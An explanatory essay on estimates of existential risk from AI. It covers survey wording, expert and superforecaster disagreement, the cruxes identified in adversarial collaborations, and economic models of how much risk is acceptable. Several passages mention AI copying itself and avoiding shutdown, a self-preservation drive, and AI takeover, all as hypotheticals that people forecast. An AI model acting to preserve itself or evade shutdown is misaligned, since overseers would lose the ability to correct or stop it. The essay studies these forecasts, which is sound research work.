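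One possible reason is that a specific story is easier to imagine. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people thought a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Some researchers may instead have thought they were supposed to assume that humans will be unable to control AI, which would make their answers conditional probabilities.

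The fourth question assumes that highly capable machines exist, which should raise the estimate if anything, but its mean is the lowest of the four. Perhaps people assigned less probability to disaster when they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

The 100-year limit made little difference. Either the researchers think that nearly all the danger will come in the next century or so, or they gave the question little thought and would have said 5 per cent for any long period.

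None of the questions separates extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey acknowledges that this leaves the probability of extinction unclear, and that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions didn't say how extinction would happen, what the AI would be able to do, or when. He is right that they are vague, but more detail doesn't always help. The question about control was more specific than the general one, and its answer makes less sense.

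Critics have also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts found the same 5 per cent median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of superhuman machines.

A different audience can give a very different answer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees at a Harvard event answered a version of the general question that added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. They had chosen to attend, answered more than two years later, and picked from ranges instead of typing a number, so nobody can tell how much the extra word contributed.

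### Why is the mean almost three times the median?

The often-quoted survey figures, a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent, come from the 100-year question. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people who answered.

If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70 per cent, the median would be 5 and the mean would be 14.4, the same as in the survey. The person who answered 70 would contribute 7 of those 14.4 points, nearly half. If that person answered 20 instead, the mean would fall to 9.4 and the median would stay at 5.

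The real answers are lopsided in the same way. The median is 5%, so an answer can be at most five points below it but up to 95 points above it. A minority with very high estimates therefore raises the mean, with no equally extreme low estimates to offset them.

Both figures are correct. The median is the typical researcher's estimate. The mean is the probability to use if you plan to pick one researcher at random and believe them, because it accounts for the chance of picking someone who says 70. A safety advocate who says "experts put the risk at 14 per cent" and an accelerationist who says "experts put it at 5" can both cite the same 655 people. Those people disagree enormously, which neither figure shows.

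You can also count how many people's estimates reach some threshold. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, but didn't publish the report until September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That may be a small rise or none, since the 2023 share had already reached 51 per cent with the wording about control. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 70 to 72 per cent. Alexander guesses that researchers would give higher numbers today, and he may be right, because they answered before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

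### Two per cent or one in 30 million?

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of wording. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity goes extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent from any cause and 2 per cent from AI. Both figures look sensible, and the one for AI falls between the 0.38 per cent that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) had given and the experts' 3 per cent.

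The researchers then asked people from the same group again, but now everyone had to complete the phrase "1 in X". Participants also saw about ten known probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

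Two per cent is 1 in 50, so the estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000. Multiplying each probability by the world's 8.2 billion people gives an average of 164 million deaths for the first answer and about 270 for the second. A government that believed the first answer would make AI safety a top priority, while one that believed the second would consider lightning a greater danger.

The test changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show that odds alone lower people's estimates. The examples clearly mattered. Karger told 80,000 Hours that when the team removed the lowest ones, several people chose the lowest number that was left. They may have had no feeling for small probabilities, or they may have been using the bottom of the list to say "very unlikely". If they only meant "very unlikely", 1 in 30 million is no closer to a real estimate than 2 per cent was.

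Other surveys suggest that many people have no stable number to report. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two samples of more than 200 people each who answered an identically worded question. The median answer was 1 per cent in one sample and 0.00001 per cent in the other, a 100,000-fold difference. In another study, the lowest available answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance".

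Answers given in words can also conflict with answers given as percentages. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated in one survey that 66 per cent of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* reports that when the group later asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median answer was 15 per cent and the mean was 26 per cent. Most people who choose "not at all likely" presumably mean a chance lower than 15 per cent.

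Officials give these figures too. Karger recalled a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI. The interviewer asked whether that meant zero, and in Karger's paraphrase she replied, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Public tables now list her at 15%, between people who are seriously worried.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made the same mistake. Somebody who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also answered 10 per cent or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a tiny probability. And researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably come across other small risks, gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. These are good reasons to think that the 5 per cent median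 doesn't stand for a belief of one in a million. But the median might still have been 1 or 2 per cent with different examples on the page, and when Karger gave his interview, nobody had yet tried the odds question on experts or superforecasters.

Karger's colleagues have begun to test which question format gets the most accurate estimates of rare events. They ask people in several formats about events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from bee stings, and compare the answers with the true figures.

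## What do people disagree about when their numbers differ?

People still disagree about p(doom) after they have agreed on exactly what they are forecasting, so vague questions can't explain the whole range of figures. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out why they still disagree.

### Four months of argument

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, according to a post by the institute and Bridget Williams. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

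The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.13 per cent. The experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI, and neither group persuaded the other much.

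Some readers blamed the participants. Scott Alexander suspected that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that some of the "AI experts" might be people who make robot arms. Peter McCluskey, a participant used to talking with people on LessWrong, wrote that he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped".

### Who was right about the short term?

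By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests, and both groups had underestimated it, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
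| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters every time. The four results aren't independent, since faster progress than expected would raise all four scores together. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but the Olympiad result alone favours them by less than 4 to 1. The results still give some support to a safety advocate who says that sceptical forecasters underestimate AI.

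It doesn't show that they underestimate the danger. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change. This algorithm does well on questions about the next two or three years because most things don't change much in that time. But it would put the chance of extinction at zero even if extinction were imminent.

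### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to test whether people would agree if they understood each other better. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would settle their dispute.

They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had argued well for it. They also recruited a "concerned" group of eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and whom they expected to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved the members of the concerned group. Because the project selected people who disagreed, the size of the gap between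 the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship that kept the economy going would not count.

The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned researchers from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

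| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate accounted for little of the small change in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4 came out. The sceptics also differed from one another more than the medians show. The highest final estimate among them was within half a percentage point of the lowest in the concerned group, but 20,000 times the lowest among the sceptics.

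Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other group's own. The one exception was the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics left it out of their summary, although the concerned group's summary of the sceptics' case included the reverse argument, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

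A person's p(doom) depends a lot on whether they assume that extinction or survival requires a series of steps to all happen. If there are ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, p(doom) is about 11 per cent if extinction requires all of them and about 89 per cent if survival does.

The two groups disagreed about more than whether a few people could survive on a remote island. When the researchers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median estimate was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent.

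### What would change their minds?

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each person estimated the chance of the event and their p(doom) if it happened. The researchers then worked out the person's p(doom) if it didn't.

They give the example of Alice, whose p(doom) is 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her p(doom) would rise to 28 per cent if that happened, so it would have to fall to 15.7 per cent if it didn't, because the weighted average of the two must equal her current estimate (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20).

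A good crux has to be reasonably likely and also make a real difference. The researchers combined the two in a measure called the value of information. If *p* is Alice's p(doom) now and *q* is her p(doom) once she knows the answer, that answer scores

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

and the value of the question is the average score of its possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's question is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. A crystal ball that told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217, so the question gives her about 2 per cent of what she would like to know. The researchers chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18.

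Alice's question is about as useful to her as some of the concerned group's best questions were to that group. Each participant's own best question tended to be more useful to them. For the median concerned participant, it was about 5 per cent as useful as knowing the outcome for certain, and for the median sceptic, nearly 10 per cent.

The researchers also calculated how much the answer to each question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, the answer would on average reduce the gap by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

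| If this happens by 2030 | Concerned p(doom) if yes / if no | Sceptics' p(doom) if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
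| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Measuring the gap in percentage points understates the effect of the METR question. If evaluators found such an AI, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold. The two groups would still be 24 points apart, but the concerned group's figure would be 25 times the sceptics', down from more than 200 times. The sceptics gave such a finding only a 1 per cent chance by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 25 per cent.

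People with low estimates are also bound to look stubborn, even if they are quite willing to change their minds, because they must think it unlikely that they will ever need to raise their estimate much. Someone whose p(doom) is 0.1 per cent cannot, without contradicting themselves, think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will later raise it to 1 per cent, because that chance alone would put today's estimate above 0.1 per cent.

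Each group would also pay most attention to its own side. If respected alignment researchers were much less worried, the concerned group would be too, but the sceptics' median would not change. For the sceptics, the most valuable information was news that superforecasters had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people expect colleagues they trust to change their minds only for a good reason, though it could also be loyalty.

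Several popular subjects of debate were nearly worthless as cruxes. The typical person in either group would not change their p(doom) after learning whether AI speeds up American economic growth by 2030, whether the issue becomes more politicised, or whether the government requires tests before companies release a model.

### Sooner or later?

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group an 88 per cent chance, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

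That difference helps to explain why the groups gave such similar answers to the thousand-year question, 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. The question also counted a wider range of bad outcomes, including average well-being below 4 out of 10. But the groups were still 31 points apart on mass death by 2100, so the wider range cannot explain all of the agreement, and the extra nine centuries must have mattered too.

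If a sceptic's 30 per cent were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100. That is about nineteen times the sceptics' final median for an existential catastrophe in the same period. So a typical sceptic must think that most of the danger comes after 2100, or that most of the bad outcomes are far less severe than the end of civilisation.

A disagreement about dates still matters a great deal. If the danger is four centuries away, people have time to see what goes wrong with early systems and fix it, and one of the main things the groups disagreed about was how well society would respond.

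The rest of the gap seems to come from what each side took as normal. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted very strong evidence for any prediction that humanity would end within a lifetime. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought humanity's prospects would be poor once something much more intelligent existed. These starting points resemble the two histories that Alexander counted. The history of inventions gave about 1 per cent, and the history of rival species gave about 93 per cent. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which comparison is right.

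The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggested that the group has no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade proven forecasters is a bad sign. The second reader has a point, but the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within two years.

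### A tool or an agent?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs that go with being more or less worried about existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth worked on AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving a p(doom).

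Their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that people exaggerate catastrophic risks. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The groups overlapped more than these descriptions suggest, since 43 per cent of all respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

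Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. It is the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Field also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

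Field concludes that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with safety research than to disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Much of the pattern may come from the safety researchers, a group of about ten people, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey, who knew the terms and were worried.

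There is also direct evidence against the idea. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence to their opponents, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Field's own respondents also barely changed their answers after each read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, though that is a weak test compared with 80 hours of study.

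Only one in ten people replied, so those who did may also have been unusually interested in the subject. That can affect the estimates a lot, as the high estimates from the self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggest.

### What has changed by 2026?

The adversarial collaboration took place a few weeks after GPT-4 came out, and both sides have seen many developments in AI since then. The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so the panel records opinions more than it tests arguments.

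The experts and superforecasters now almost agree on timing. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 per cent. In April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

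The two groups also rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

In the next survey, in May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and experts gave 62 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives only the experts' medians, so it is unclear whether the gap of 2022 has closed. Those medians were 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Experts don't appear to have become more alarmed, since the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12 per cent without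 assuming any particular speed, although they were different people.

Those two medians make the old Olympiad forecasts more relevant. If faster progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely, someone who was wrong about the speed may also have been wrong about the danger. The sceptics of 2023 would have given this inference little weight, since learning that AI could solve new mathematical problems would have raised their median only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

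Experts who agree that AI is dangerous can still fear different things. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* each chose from a list of 24 the three risks that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 per cent of the lists.

### Were any accelerationists in the room?

Very few participants in these studies appear to have been accelerationists. The institute chose its sceptics for their low estimates and good arguments, and many of them were uneasy about their own figures. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one wrote. Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. Andreessen seems unlikely to say either of these things, so a sceptical superforecaster is a poor substitute for an accelerationist,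 even when both would say 0.1 per cent.

Field asked people when they wanted AGI built, and one of the possible answers was "as fast as possible." They also rated the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.4 among people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. That fits with Andreessen's view of AI as code that people own and control, but few of the 111 respondents worked in industry, and Field didn't ask whether anyone identified with e/acc.

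In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Theirs is the only study here that is likely to include accelerationism's best-known voices, since those episodes include the interviews with Verdon and Andreessen. They compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and looked for the disagreements that did not follow from another disagreement.

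About 40 per cent of these disagreements were over causes, such as whether a network of good AIs could contain a bad one. Another 26 per cent were over forecasts, 19 per cent over current facts and 11 per cent over values. The speakers argued about facts much less than they mentioned them, since facts made up nearly 39 per cent of what they said. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a failure. One of the optimists' main arguments, which Andreessen also makes, was that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people and did not evolve.

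Koçak and colleagues had two people check 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the check didn't cover how the models sorted the disagreements. Speakers left more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them.

Values may matter more for e/acc than for the average guest. The movement's founders declared that they have no particular allegiance to biological life, and someone who holds this view could agree with a safety advocate about every probability and still not call the result doom. When the institute asked for the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force in the world, it also noted that not every participant would necessarily think this was bad.

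## Do the numbers explain who wants to stop and who wants to speed up?

The studies of disagreement included too few accelerationists to show whether p(doom) figures explain what people want to do about AI. Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from 21 November 2025 about banning superintelligence, is a better test. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put the chance of losing control of AI at over 90 per cent. Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of a deadly AI takeover at "0.01% or something like that".

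Liron Shapira, who moderated, gave Ball's figure as 0.1 per cent. In his closing remarks, Shapira called the two men's policies "totally downstream" of their numbers. He thought they would favour very similar policies if their numbers met halfway, at 25 or 40 per cent.

### What Tegmark and Ball want

A month earlier, Tegmark's institute had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In the debate he described something closer to a licence. A company would have to calculate the harms and benefits of a powerful new system, as drug companies do for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and independent experts would decide whether to allow it. The law wouldn't need to define superintelligence, only list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons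 or overthrowing the government. Companies could keep building AI tools they can control, for example to discover drugs or drive cars.

Tegmark agrees that people usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, as they did with cars. He thinks this stops working once a single accident could be too many.

Ball doubts that a legal definition could cover dangerous systems without also covering useful ones. He expects that by about 2030 there will be AI that is better than anyone at mathematics, coding and legal reasoning but poses none of the risks Tegmark fears. He also argues that researchers have to build large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only a government-approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly.

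He also worries that a licensing agency wouldn't limit itself to extinction risk. AI threatens many jobs and established businesses, and he expects the people who stand to lose to use the agency to block it. He said he wouldn't worry if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because all nine justices would say no. But a panel that included trade unions and asked whether a model might eliminate jobs could well say yes. He would rather let courts and companies develop standards from experience, and put controls on physical bottlenecks. For instance, firms that make DNA to order could be required to check that a customer isn't building a pathogen.

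### Would they agree if they shared a number?

The two figures measure different things. Ball estimated the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people. Tegmark estimated the chance that people lose control, which they could survive, if companies may legally launch a superintelligence without anyone's approval. He called himself "quite optimistic" about what will happen, because he doesn't think China will allow a race to build something nobody can control.

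Tegmark also asked whether "a permanent 1984" would count as doom, but nobody answered. The answer could greatly change Ball's figure. Ball himself fears a state in which a few people control the means of violence and a large underclass has little power over how it lives. He said this seemed "very likely", and that licensing would make it "substantially likelier". Many people would call such a state doom if it lasted for ever. By their definition, Ball has a high p(doom) and opposes licensing partly because of it.

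Tegmark would probably still want licences if he lowered his figure to 1 per cent. He says a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must show that the reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. That is a yearly risk below 0.01 per cent, and a meltdown would do far less harm than extinction.

If Ball raised his figure to 25 per cent, he would probably want more regulation. He accepts that lawsuits can't deal with the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for the damage. As Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" But Ball thinks a licensing system could make AI less safe. If he is right, a higher p(doom) strengthens the case against licensing.

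Ball's low number partly reflects his trust in companies. He thinks that if a model looked able to overthrow the government, OpenAI or Google would hold it back and call the authorities. Tegmark replied that the makers of the drug thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What if superintelligence is just weak* traces the dispute with Ball to disagreement about how much even a superintelligence could get done by being clever. Beliefs like these affect both a person's p(doom) and the policies they support, so the two would tend to correlate even if nobody derived a policy from a number.

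### Same number, opposite policies

A p(doom) can't tell you whether to build AI unless you also know what you would gain and lose. Let G be the gain if AI goes well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both compared with not building it. Building is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × G − p × L > 0

which is the same as

p < G ÷ (G + L)

Nadia and Tom both put p(doom) at 10 per cent. Nadia has an incurable illness that advanced AI might cure, and she thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as success would be good. The highest risk she would accept is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, so she wants to go ahead. Tom thinks mostly about the generations who would never be born, and considers a catastrophe 99 times as bad as success would be good. His limit is 1 per cent, so he wants to stop.

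Tom, the safety advocate, would still want to stop if his p(doom) fell to 2 per cent, and Nadia, the accelerationist, would still want to go ahead if hers rose to 18 per cent. A public table of p(doom) estimates would then make Nadia look far more worried than Tom.

### How much would a pause change?

Governments rarely face a choice between building AI and never building it. They consider pauses, licences and safety rules, and the test for each, as for a decision to hurry, is how much it changes the risk. The average value of building AI is G − p × (G + L), so lowering p by an amount d is worth d × (G + L). If a pause costs C, because the benefits come later, it is worthwhile only if

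d > C ÷ (G + L)

Suppose a pause would lose Nadia 5 per cent of the gain. With G = 1 and L = 4, it has to lower the risk by more than 0.05 ÷ (1 + 4), or one percentage point, to be worthwhile. If she thinks the risk is 3 per cent and a pause would cut it to 1 per cent, she should support the pause. If she thinks the risk is 20 per cent and a pause would leave it there, she has no reason to pause, though she might have a reason never to build AI.

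Two people who both put the risk at 20 per cent can disagree about whether a pause would lower it. A pause might fail because a rival country carries on, or because researchers can't learn to control advanced systems without any to study. It might work well if researchers mainly need time.

Shapira is right about very low numbers, though. No policy can remove more risk than exists, so if Ball's 0.01 per cent is correct, even a perfect law against AI takeovers would lower the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. A low p(doom) can therefore be reason enough to reject an expensive policy, but a policy still has to work to be justified when p(doom) is high.

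Even a 0.01 per cent risk might justify spending a lot of money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value Americans place on avoiding a risk of death, typically about $10 million per life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones calculates that if the danger is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on prevention, depending on how well the spending works. By the same arithmetic, removing Ball's 0.01 per cent risk would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in all.

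### Growth against extinction

Jones had already tried to work out how much risk is worth taking. In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* published a version in 2024.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If people run the AI for another year, they therefore lose 1 per cent of that value, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption, and gain 10 per cent of a year's consumption. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should switch the AI off when the loss reaches 10 per cent.

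How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much to well-being as the one before, and people should run the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer, with a total extinction risk of 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about one in three. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before, and the risk worth taking is 2 per cent.

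If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2 per cent risk each year, running it costs 12 per cent of a year's consumption and gains only 10 per cent. People shouldn't switch it on, whichever of the three values is right. So in this model a small disagreement about the danger can matter a great deal, as Shapira would expect, but so can a disagreement about how much good more wealth would do.

Jones also considered a risk that people take only once, when they first use the AI. His cutoff is again G ÷ (G + L), where L is the value of life without the AI and G is the improvement the AI brings.

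| γ | Highest acceptable risk: 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk. People who already have plenty "do not need a 4th flat screen TV", as Jones (2025) put it in a set of slides, but they want more years to enjoy what they have.

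Jones assumes that AI would halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This changes the result so much because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra televisions do, and it makes no difference to the person who dies whether the cause was cancer or AI. Two people with γ = 2 and a p(doom) of 10 per cent should therefore disagree about building AI if one expects it to cure cancer and the other expects it only to make people richer.

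Jones points out that, in the model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and they would accept less of it.

Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI doesn't affect how long people live. If AI halves the death rate, caring more raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. But Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine could halve it within a century, waiting would deprive only a few generations of longer lives, and a 90 per cent risk of extinction would be far too much to accept to avoid the wait.

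### From 97 per cent to 2 per cent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, who helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years, but might expect 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

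Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, it is often better to wait, though usually for less than ten years. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he also counts only people who already exist. He said in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct point of view.

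The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's conclusion. In *Full speed ahead!*, he notes that Bostrom hasn't changed his mind about the danger but reached an accelerationist conclusion anyway. He thinks most people would say you were crazy if you offered them a life of 1,000 years in return for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his view, nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. That objection would apply even if the risk were small, just as a surgeon needs the patient's consent for a fairly safe operation.

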